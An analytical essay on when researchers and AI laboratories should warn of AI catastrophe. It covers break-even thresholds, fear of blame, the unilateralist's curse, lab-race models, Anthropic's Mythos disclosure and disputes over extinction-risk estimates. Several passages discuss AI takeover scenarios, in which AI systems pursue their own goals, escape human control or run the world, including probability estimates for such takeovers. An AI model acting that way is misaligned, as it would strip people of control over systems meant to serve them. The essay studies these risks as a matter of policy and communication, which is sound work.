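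p > b/(b + r).

If being wrong would hurt the researcher as much as being right would help, this private threshold is 50%. If it would hurt four times as much, the threshold is 80%. The formula does not include L, so the researcher would want to be equally sure before warning of a disaster that could kill ten people or one that could kill a billion. In the cost-loss model, by contrast, a warning that would avert a loss 1,000 times its cost is worth giving at a probability of 0.1%.

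For the worst disasters the private threshold is higher still. No one would survive to credit a person who correctly predicted human extinction, so r is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. People may also treat a disaster that a warning prevented as a false alarm, so self-interest can raise the threshold for effective warnings, which ought to be lower. Suppose that b equals r and that a warning has a 30% chance of preventing a real disaster, in which case the warner gets only blame. The private threshold then rises from 50% to 71%. If the chance of prevention is 50% or more, no probability of disaster is high enough for warning to serve the warner's own interests.

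Other incentives lower the private threshold. If colleagues would later find out that the researcher knew of the danger and said nothing, the researcher also stands to lose by staying silent. When that loss, b and r are all equal, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%. Some people also gain from the attention a warning brings, whether or not they are right. If that attention is worth g, the threshold is (b − g)/(b + r), and anyone for whom g is larger than b has a reason to warn even when a catastrophe is very unlikely. A campaign group that needs donations or a company that wants its product to look powerful could be in this position.

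Most researchers presumably care about both their reputations and other people. If they count b and r on the same scale as C and L, their threshold is (C + b)/(eL + b + r). Setting b and r at 5C each raises the threshold from 5% to 20% when eL is 20C, and from 0.1% to 0.6% when eL is 1,000C. A researcher who shared Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would still warn in the second case. When people with such estimates stay silent about a severe danger, they probably either give other people's losses much less than full weight or doubt that speaking would do any good.

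### Experiments on the fear of blame

Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, reported ten studies with 5,342 participants and concluded that people are reluctant to warn of unlikely but large dangers because they expect to be blamed for alarmism and wasted resources if nothing happens.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Half were told that the warning would be public, and half that it would be anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to warn was 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group, while concern about blame was 4.12 and 2.90, respectively. Both groups were told that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. In practice, decision-makers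 would often take an anonymous warning less seriously, so anonymity could lower e as well as b.

To find out whether the probability itself mattered, the researchers asked 539 Americans to imagine warning of a storm. Some were told that the storm was 1% likely but would kill 100 million people, and the others that it was 99% likely and would kill one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but a warning about the first storm will almost certainly look wrong afterwards. Participants rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to make the warning anonymous. The average was 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one. The 381 participants in a Chinese version were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases.

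People in relevant positions showed the same pattern. The researchers asked 498 elected local officials in the United States to imagine a newspaper article warning of a loss of revenue. The officials leaned further toward anonymity for a 1% chance of losing $100 million than for a 99% chance of losing $1 million, though the gap was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Another study asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to consider warning of two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate. Their worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for the severe risk and 2.96 for the moderate one. This is the most direct evidence about AI, but it measures worry about criticism, which may not stop researchers from giving a warning.

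The worry about being blamed for a false alarm seems justified. People tend to show outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. Caviola and colleagues found that participants considered a warning less justifiable if the danger had not appeared, and so did a sample of judges and lawyers, whose work requires them to judge conduct fairly. Participants blamed a mistaken warner less, and trusted them more, if the warner had said that the danger was unlikely but worth addressing. They were also more willing to warn when there was objective evidence, such as an asteroid that anyone could see.

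Novel technological risks seldom offer such evidence. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) drew lessons from cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature. He observed that scientists have to speculate about novel risks because data are scarce, and that they may face disapproval both for holding unconventional views and for being doomsayers. Wrongly dismissing these scientists can be very harmful.

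Most of these studies measured what people said they would do in imagined situations, and no participant actually gave up a quarter of their income or lost a job. In the virus study, average willingness to warn was slightly above the midpoint of the scale even in public, so fear of blame weakened the inclination to warn without removing it. The studies are good evidence that this fear exists and is stronger for unlikely dangers, but not of how many real warnings it prevents.

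### The first person to speak

Caviola and colleagues also found that people were much more likely to warn of an unlikely danger if someone else already had, since they would then share any blame. In a simulation, this effect could set off a cascade in which the most worried people spoke first and made it easier for others to speak.

Five researchers might put the danger at 55%, 35%, 27%, 21% and 10%. If everyone who has spoken shares the blame for a false alarm equally, and the full blame is as large as the credit for being right, the private threshold is 50% for the first to speak, 33% for the second, 25% for the third, 20% for the fourth and 17% for the fifth. The first four will speak in turn, and the fifth will stay silent. If the most worried researcher had put the danger at 45%, none of them would have spoken.

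The burst of statements after Coxon's resignation fits this pattern, although the sudden attention would have encouraged people to speak even without a cascade. If it was a cascade, the number of warnings is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. In the example, almost the same beliefs lead to either four warnings or none, depending on one person's estimate.

### How many researchers can make one false alarm likely

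If the most worried person speaks first, that person may be the one who has made the largest mistake. Suppose 20 researchers independently look for signs of a catastrophe, and each has a false alarm rate of 5%. If there is no danger, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, described this as a general problem. Several people can each take some action that affects everyone. Each estimates its value to the common good, with an unbiased random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one of them wrongly thinks a harmful action is good, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is

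1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If the true value of the action is one standard deviation below zero, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one person acts is then about 50% in a group of four and 97% in a group of 20. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

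One remedy is for each person to demand more evidence as the group grows. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, each member of a group of two should act only if their own estimate of the action's value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. Each person should imagine being the only one who wants to act, and consider what the others' reluctance implies about their own estimate. But people can do much better by pooling their judgments. The table shows the results for 20 researchers whose evidence has a d′ of 1 and whose errors are independent.

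| How the researchers decide | False alarm rate of the group | Hit rate of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Each warns alone, with a false alarm rate of 5% | 64% | 99.8% |
| Each warns alone, with a false alarm rate of 0.26% | 5% | 52% |
| They warn only if at least three of them would have warned alone | 7.5% | 92% |
| They combine all their evidence | 5% | 99.8% |

Stricter individual thresholds prevent most false alarms but miss nearly half of the real dangers. The simple rule of waiting for three people to agree is far better. Combining the evidence is better still, because errors in different directions largely cancel out.

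When sharing everything is impractical or leaves people disagreeing, Bostrom and colleagues suggest following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or acting only if a vote would probably favor it. They summarize this advice as "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The discussion took place at Asilomar the following February and led to guidelines for resuming the work.

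A vote among AI researchers would require deciding who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to take an action only because they judged it harmful and never acquired the means. With warnings, the people left out could instead be those who favor acting. People who found AI most frightening may never have joined a laboratory, or may have left, so a vote among current employees could underestimate the danger. Including everyone the technology affects would correct this, but many of them know little about it.

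The opposite mistake occurs when any one person can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. A company's approval process can have the same effect on warnings. If five managers must all approve a researcher's public statement and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the company will block 41% of the statements it ought to allow.

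### Shared evidence and suppressed warnings

The figure of 64% assumes that the 20 researchers make independent errors, but they have probably read many of the same arguments. If they have only five independent sources of evidence among them, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to 23%. Pooling also becomes less useful: at a 5% false alarm rate, the combined evidence detects 72% of real dangers instead of 99.8%. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to Bostrom and colleagues, pointed out that if most people take their opinion from one guru, a majority vote mainly counts the guru's opinion many times.

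The reply argued that people already have too many reasons not to act alone, including conformity, loyalty to friends, and punishments that range from prison to a missed promotion. Another rule in favor of conformity, it said, would add to this pressure. The reply's examples of people who did good by acting alone include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a report of incoming American missiles to be false. Bostrom and colleagues had already noted that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among colleagues with access to the papers. They accept that their principle would make the bias worse in a group already biased against acting alone.

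The studies of blame suggest that such a bias exists for warnings about unlikely dangers. It counteracts the unilateralist's curse, but inefficiently. Suppose that fear silences nine in ten of the researchers who would otherwise have warned. The group's false alarm rate falls from 64% to 9.5%, but its hit rate also falls, from 99.8% to 41%. Waiting for three researchers to agree gives slightly fewer false alarms and more than twice as many hits, because the warning then depends on how many of them find the evidence convincing rather than on which of them are brave enough to speak.

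Fear also makes silence harder to interpret. If 19 colleagues with independent evidence have all decided not to warn, a researcher who is the only one worried should take their silence very seriously. Without fear of blame, it divides the odds of danger by about 114, enough to reduce a 10% estimate to 0.1%. If fear would have silenced nine in ten of them anyway, it divides the odds by only 1.5, and the estimate falls to 7%. Before deferring to silent colleagues, a researcher should ask them privately what they think, because their answers are far more informative than their public silence.

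The curse is also weaker for some warnings than for others. Another commenter on the reply argued that a piece of writing can achieve little until many readers agree with it. A researcher who warns in general terms that AI is dangerous can't start a pause without first persuading officials and the public, but publishing instructions for a biological weapon to prove that a model can produce them could cause irreversible harm without anyone's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of *The Progressive*, a magazine that worked out and published the secret mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. The case for consulting others first is much stronger when a warning contains dangerous details.

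A warning can also set off a race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this triggered the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

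### Laboratories in a race

AI laboratories may worry less about looking foolish than about falling behind. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two competing laboratories. Each has a private system for detecting danger and must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

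The first result is a "hysteresis trap", named after hysteresis, the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. Each laboratory sets its threshold for action too high because it fears falling behind its competitors, so the laboratories fail to act together even when warnings are compelling.

A simple calculation shows how competition can raise the threshold. Suppose that a safety project costs a laboratory $1 billion and would save it $20 billion if the danger is real. The break-even probability is 5%. If the laboratory would also lose a lead worth $4 billion by acting alone, the threshold is 25%. If its rival's recklessness would undo half the benefit as well, the threshold is 50%. At any probability between 5% and 50%, both laboratories would be better off if both acted, but neither has a reason to go first. (These figures are illustrative and do not come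 from the ICML model.)

One laboratory could try to persuade the other with evidence of the danger, but the other may suspect that the first is exaggerating the risk to slow down a competitor. In the ICML model, selective disclosure meant to make a warning sound more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence.

In signal detection theory, an alarming result is weaker evidence of danger if a laboratory selected it from many tests. Suppose a test gives an alarming result for 60% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. If both laboratories chose a single test in advance, an alarming result has a likelihood ratio of 2. If one laboratory instead runs ten independent tests and reveals only one alarming result, it will almost always have such a result to reveal, whether the model is dangerous or safe. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.03, and the rival should hardly change its mind. The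 laboratory can avoid this problem by disclosing all ten results or letting the rival choose the test.

According to the ICML model, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. But a rival with models advanced enough to reproduce the danger is probably close behind, which is when the leader has the most to fear from slowing down. Evidence that an outsider can check, such as a flaw in published software, does not have this problem.

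*Racing to Ruin*, summarized by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*, models two companies competing under the threat of disaster. It finds that the companies can coordinate a slowdown, but that this depends on some transparency about each company's progress and on whether each can regard the other as trustworthy and rational.

Even a real accident might not slow the race to deploy AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows how dangerous AI has become. Competitors would raise their estimates of the harm, but if the winner takes nearly everything, each would still want to deploy first. A warning shot could even speed up the race if each competitor rates its own prospects above its rival's. In this model, a warning shot helps only if it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments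 to make companies liable for the harm they cause. A warning that convinces the laboratories of the danger may therefore avert little of the loss unless it also leads to new rules.

### When a warning accelerates a rival

A warning that everyone believes can still do harm. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can reduce the danger, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But because dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, the warning is also evidence that the laboratory has made progress, and a competitor may make its next investment sooner to catch up.

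A warning gives a competitor a reason to be careful, because it confirms the danger, but also a reason to hurry, because it suggests that the laboratory that issued it has made progress. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that find evidence of danger are advanced, and the competitor benefits from hurrying if the chance that the warning came from an advanced laboratory is at least 60%. Advanced laboratories withhold their findings more often because they have a valuable lead and so lose more when a rival speeds up.

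With moderate rewards for reporting, the rival hurries after only some warnings. If it never hurried, advanced laboratories would report as readily as others and 70% of warnings would come from them, so the rival would gain by hurrying. If it always hurried, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that their share of warnings would fall to 44%, and the rival would no longer gain. The two sides settle where that share is exactly 60% and the rival hurries after 61% of all warnings. There, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger report it, compared with 28% of the others, so silence from the leading laboratory is less reassuring than silence from one that is behind.

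Let x be the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning, a the amount by which acceleration raises the probability of an accident, and m the amount by which the defenders' response lowers it. The warning lowers the risk of an accident if

xa < m.

In the example, a is 4 percentage points and m is 3, so a warning reduces the risk on average if the rival accelerates less than 75% of the time.

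Ding proved that warnings always meet this condition on average if the laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too. Reporting takes effort and may provoke a rival, so the laboratory would warn only if the defenders' response outweighed the added risk. This result is no longer guaranteed if the laboratory also receives an outside reward, such as a subsidy or favorable publicity. The table shows what happens in the example as that reward grows. The reward is in arbitrary units, and the changes in risk are in percentage points.

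| Outside reward | Projects that give a warning | Warnings after which the rival accelerates | Change in accident risk per warning | Average change over all projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 11% | −2.5 | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.6% | 37.5% | −1.5 | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4.2% | 61% | −0.6 | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 7.7% | 100% | +1.0 | +0.077 |

Without a reward, each warning does the most good, but laboratories issue very few because they ignore the harm that an accident would do to others. A small reward leads to more warnings and nearly doubles the total benefit. A large reward makes warnings harmful because the rival then accelerates every time.

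When the reward rises from 1.725 to 3.25, only the rival's behavior changes. Every warning is still true, and 60% of warnings still come from advanced laboratories, so an observer might not notice the change. Ding also finds that having a confidential way to warn defenders, alongside public warnings, can greatly reduce the acceleration.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the rival believing it can catch up. If the leader were too far ahead, news of its progress could make the rival give up. The model also suits some dangers better than others. Defenders can repair a software flaw within weeks, so m may be large, but nobody has a comparable repair for a superintelligence that escapes human control. A warning of that danger has to work by changing laws or the laboratories' plans. If it changes neither, even a small chance of accelerating a rival could make it harmful. But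 a competitor would learn very little about anyone's progress from a general warning like Coxon's.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company withheld the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access so they could repair their systems. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom among the first partners. Anthropic gave participants $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security.

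Platformer reported that Mythos's dangerous abilities had come from general improvements, not from special training in hacking. Evidence of the danger was therefore also evidence of progress, as in Ding's model. The announcement revealed more than the warnings in that model do, because competitors could read directly about Mythos's abilities, including some of its benchmark results.

It is not clear whether the announcement led any rival to work faster. OpenAI soon expanded its own program of restricted access to cybersecurity tools, but the program had existed since February, and wider access for defenders does not necessarily mean a faster race. Ding points out that a fair test would compare a rival's actions with the plans it had before the warning. There is better evidence that laboratories generally react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI has reported that it began work on the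 Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared it to announcing a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Anthropic was in fact giving away $100 million worth of access, although free access can also attract future customers. Altman had his own interest, since he runs a competing company and was arguing for broader releases.

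### Warnings as marketing

Altman's charge is one version of the suspicion, which Jones shared, that the industry's warnings are advertising. Serazio (2026) applied that suspicion to warnings of extinction in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Coxon had written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio replied that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. He joked that if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle your emails. He noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering selling shares to the public, and thought talk of doom helped the sale whether or not anyone intended it to.

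Anthropic has used the dangers of AI as a theme in an advertisement. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI. The commercial suggests that the company did not expect talk of danger to drive customers away. It doesn't show that fear attracts customers, because a company might also run such an ad to be known for taking risks seriously.

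An unintended benefit gives the warner no reason to lower the threshold. Coxon had given up unvested shares in Anthropic, so the suspicion fits him poorly. It fits a company better, since g, the value of attention, can be large for a firm that needs investors. A company could also benefit by choosing which of its employees' sincere warnings to publicize.

How much an outsider should discount a company's warning depends on how often the company would give it if there were no real danger. Suppose that a company without a commercial motive would warn in 80% of cases with a real danger and 5% of cases without one. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises a 1% probability of danger to 14%. If the prospect of publicity changes those figures to 95% and 60%, the ratio is about 1.6, and the same warning, though it may still be true, raises the probability only to 1.6%.

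Independent checks largely remove this problem. When software engineers can confirm that a flaw exists, Anthropic's motives for reporting it hardly affect whether they should repair it. Engineers cannot confirm a forecast of extinction in that way, so listeners must rely more on the forecaster's reasoning and honesty. A costly action is also more convincing than a statement. Anthropic gave up some revenue by keeping Mythos from the public, though scarcity may have increased demand for it.

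Commercial motives probably distort which dangers a company mentions as well as how often it warns. Warning that its model can find flaws in the world's software advertises the model's skill, while warning that it left a model's safeguards off makes the company look careless. A company therefore has a reason to set the threshold too low for the first kind of danger and too high for the second.

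## When the probability and the loss are disputed

Even a warner with no private motives needs values for p and L, and people disagree about both. Some estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity are hundreds of times higher than others. The loss depends on how much future generations count, and if the loss has no limit, the threshold falls to zero. A critic could fairly say that the formulas give exact-looking answers based on invented numbers.

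### The case against estimates of extinction risk

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can convince a skeptic by counting similar events, deriving the probability from a theory, or having a good forecasting record, and that none of these works for extinction by AI.

Car insurers can estimate risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. There are no similar past cases for AI, because neither the extinction of animal species nor the industrial revolution shows whether people will build superintelligence or keep control of it. Astronomers haven't seen a catastrophic asteroid impact either, but they can estimate the danger by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. The danger from AI depends on future inventions and political choices, and nobody has a reliable model of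 either.

That leaves personal judgment, which is hard to check. Someone who predicts elections well may still be badly wrong about AI, and a forecaster's record is little guide to how they handle rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never announces less than 1%. By one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this person was worse than someone without that habit. They also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who already worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it.

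Their conclusion is about governments. They believe a state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who restrict AI owe the public an explanation that no forecaster can supply. But they accept that forecasts may help private decision makers, and a researcher deciding whether to speak is one. The objection is therefore much stronger against a ban than against a warning. It still matters to a warner who wants a ban, because officials who find the estimate arbitrary are less likely to act, which lowers e.

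A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI would increase it, as they claim. They argue in a note that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reason to demand more evidence for a law, but it doesn't make silence neutral. Someone who stays silent when the break-even probability is 0.1% is acting as if p were lower than that, even if they refuse to name a number.

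Their later work puts less weight on probabilities. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their 2025 essay of the same name, they still held that estimates of AI risk lack the foundations that insurers' figures have. The essay itself recommends reducing uncertainty and building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that restricting access to dangerous models is costly and would gain only a few months before similar models became widely available, while better software defenses and screening of orders for synthetic DNA would help for longer.

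In terms of the threshold formula, they now argue that restrictions have a high C and a low e. That argument holds even if someone finds a good way to estimate p. But it mainly concerns people who misuse AI, and DNA screening would protect much less against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

### What the current estimates refer to

Forecasts of "doom" often describe different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall's *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) asked what could be similarly bad.

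Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave two estimates in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in lectures in Toronto he saw a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world and nobody could stop them. He called this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and higher if developers take no precautions. He said he was speaking as a private citizen. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) notes that Evan Hubinger's figure was also personal, not an official Anthropic estimate.

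Surveys of experts give lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of the risk of a catastrophe related to AI, which are 0.3% for the period to 2030 and 2% for the period to 2050. The institute's expert panel defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In late 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting political and other events) spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

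| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover if development continues at full speed | Three years | About 50% |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% |
| Experts cited in 2026 | AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | 0.3% |
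| Experts cited in 2026 | AI-related catastrophe | By 2050 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None stated | Half said 5% or more |

People who repeat a probability can easily lose track of the event and period it refers to. Axios reported Amodei's 25% in the words shown in the table, but the Forecasting Research Institute described it as a chance of human extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly and then rewrote it as "by 2030". The wording of a survey matters too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the question in the 2023 survey.

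Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. If an AI takeover had a 50% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity, Christiano's 10% would imply about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe within a year, roughly 17 times the probability the experts gave for the whole period to 2030.

Many estimates also leave out how people would respond. The formula uses the probability of catastrophe if nobody acts, but another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that this is hard to define for AI. Companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do as they ask. A warner can avoid this problem by comparing the future with and without one particular warning and directly estimating the product pe, which is the amount by which the warning reduces the chance of catastrophe.

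### When the exact probability does not matter

A rough probability may be enough to decide whether to warn. A warning is worthwhile if every defensible value of p is above the break-even probability, and silence is better if every defensible value is below it.

In the earlier example of a warning that might lead to a one-year restriction on AI, the threshold for extinction was only about 0.004% even with C at its high estimate, which nearly settles the question for extinction. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, both far above the threshold. When a US official called herself an optimist with an estimate of 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. Their remark implies an optimistic estimate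 of about 0.015%, which is still about four times the threshold.

So the skeptics and the concerned group should agree about this warning if they accept the other numbers. But if e were 100 times smaller and C stayed the same, the threshold would be about 0.4%, and they would disagree again. When the potential loss is this large, a warning's effectiveness can matter as much as the probability of the danger.

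The answer is less clear for a disaster that would kill a million people. With the original e of 0.005, eL is $50 billion, so if C is $2.5 billion, the threshold is 5%. Suppose informed people's estimates of p range from 1% to 20%. At 1%, the warning loses $2 billion on average, and at 20% it gains $7.5 billion. The dispute therefore affects whether to warn, but the two sides need to settle only whether p is above 5%.

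They could narrow the range by breaking the danger into parts they can measure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with Bayesian networks, which connect uncertain events through probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Its example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Analysts can study how AI changes the realism, personalization and number of messages, then combine the results. This partly answers the reliability objection for crimes that already happen often, but nobody has similar data on the steps that would lead to extinction.

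Or the warner could request a different measure. If C fell below $500 million and the warning remained equally effective, the threshold would be below 1%, and everyone in the dispute should support the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, so that no estimate of p is needed. The reader who replied to them wanted policies that would also help if the risk turned out to be high. That condition matters because a measure cheap enough to satisfy everybody may avert very little.

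People can also favor the same response while disagreeing about the risk of extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a separate survey in which researchers' main worries were more immediate than extinction.

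### Averages and ignorance

A warner who cannot narrow the range of probabilities might average it. To minimize expected cost, they should weight each probability by how likely they think it is to be correct. Someone who is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 20%, should use about 2.1%. That is about 21 times the 0.1% they consider most likely, because the 10% chance of a much higher risk contributes most of the expected loss.

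Averaging different people's estimates is harder to justify. The ordinary mean of the skeptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% is about 12.6%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.6%. If the threshold is 5%, only the ordinary mean supports a warning. The ordinary mean suits a listener who thinks each group is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are trying to measure the same quantity and tend to be wrong by some multiple.

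Lohn doubts that a single number should represent this much ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with three visible faces, one showing a star and two blank. Someone who assumes the hidden faces resemble the visible ones will put the probability of a star at 1/3. But only one of the six faces is certain to have a star, so the "belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have stars, so its "plausibility" is 4/6, and the gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance.

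Two experts could both estimate a 25% chance of extinction while having very different amounts of evidence. One might have evidence that supports 25% for catastrophe and 75% against it. The other might have evidence that supports only 0.1% for catastrophe and 0.3% against it, with the remaining 99.6% unknown. The ratio is 1 to 3 in both cases, but the second expert knows almost nothing. Lohn therefore recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

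Officials could learn from the answers where research could help most, but not always whether to warn. With a threshold of 5%, the second expert's belief is too low to require a warning, while the plausibility, 99.7%, is too high to rule one out. Officials still need a rule for acting under that much ignorance.

### Losses without limit

The break-even probability, C/(eL), approaches zero as L grows. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) calculates that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average, counting only people alive today. Benthall notes that the loss could extend to every human life until the sun burns out. If L includes a trillion lives at $10 million each, the restriction example has a threshold of about 1 in 3 million, even with C at its high estimate. If L is infinite, any warning with some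 chance of helping meets the threshold, however weak the evidence.

An infinite loss also makes it impossible to compare warnings by their expected benefits. A warning that reduces the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points and one that reduces it by a millionth of a point both have an infinite expected benefit.

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman proved a related result called the dismal theorem. He asked how much consumption people should give up now to guarantee a little more in the future. Because they have limited data, the probabilities they assign to extreme outcomes fall slowly as the outcomes get worse. In his model, each further loss also hurts more as people become poorer, and the harm rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the harm grows fast enough relative to the fall in probability, the amount worth giving up is infinite.

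A small difference in how quickly probabilities fall as losses grow can decide whether the expected loss is modest or infinite. Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 1 in 5, a loss of 100 has a probability of 1 in 25, and each further tenfold increase is five times less likely. These losses add 2, 4, 8 and so on to the expected total, which never stops growing. If each tenfold increase were 20 times less likely, starting from 1 in 20 for a loss of 10, they would add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, for a total of 1. Nobody has enough data on extreme catastrophes to measure how quickly their probabilities fall.

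Weitzman thought that cost-benefit analyses of such dangers depend heavily on how the analyst treats the worst outcomes, but he did not conclude that people should spend everything on the climate. The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. He added that, by the same reasoning, people should pay unlimited amounts to avoid a tiny chance of a deadly asteroid.

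In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky named another version of the problem "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness justifies belief in God. In Nick Bostrom's telling, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something worth far more. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until its expected value exceeds that of the wallet. Someone with no evidence of an AI catastrophe could similarly make any warning seem worthwhile by describing a large enough loss.

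Narayanan and Kapoor compare arguments for making extinction by AI everyone's top priority to Pascal's wager. The comparison is unfair to Hubinger, because at a probability above 10%, the restriction example supports a warning without counting anyone not yet born. The comparison fits someone who concedes that the danger is one in a billion and relies on trillions of future lives to make up for the low probability.

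### Keeping the threshold above zero

Setting a maximum for L keeps the threshold above zero, but the choice of maximum can decide whether a warning is justified. At $10 million for each person alive today, L in the restriction example is about $80 quadrillion. That is more than 600 times what the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay that much for safety. If L were instead ten years of world output, about $1.2 quadrillion, the threshold would rise from 0.004% to about 0.24%, and the skeptics' 0.1% would be too low to justify the warning. A maximum also means that once a disaster reaches it, further deaths add nothing to L.

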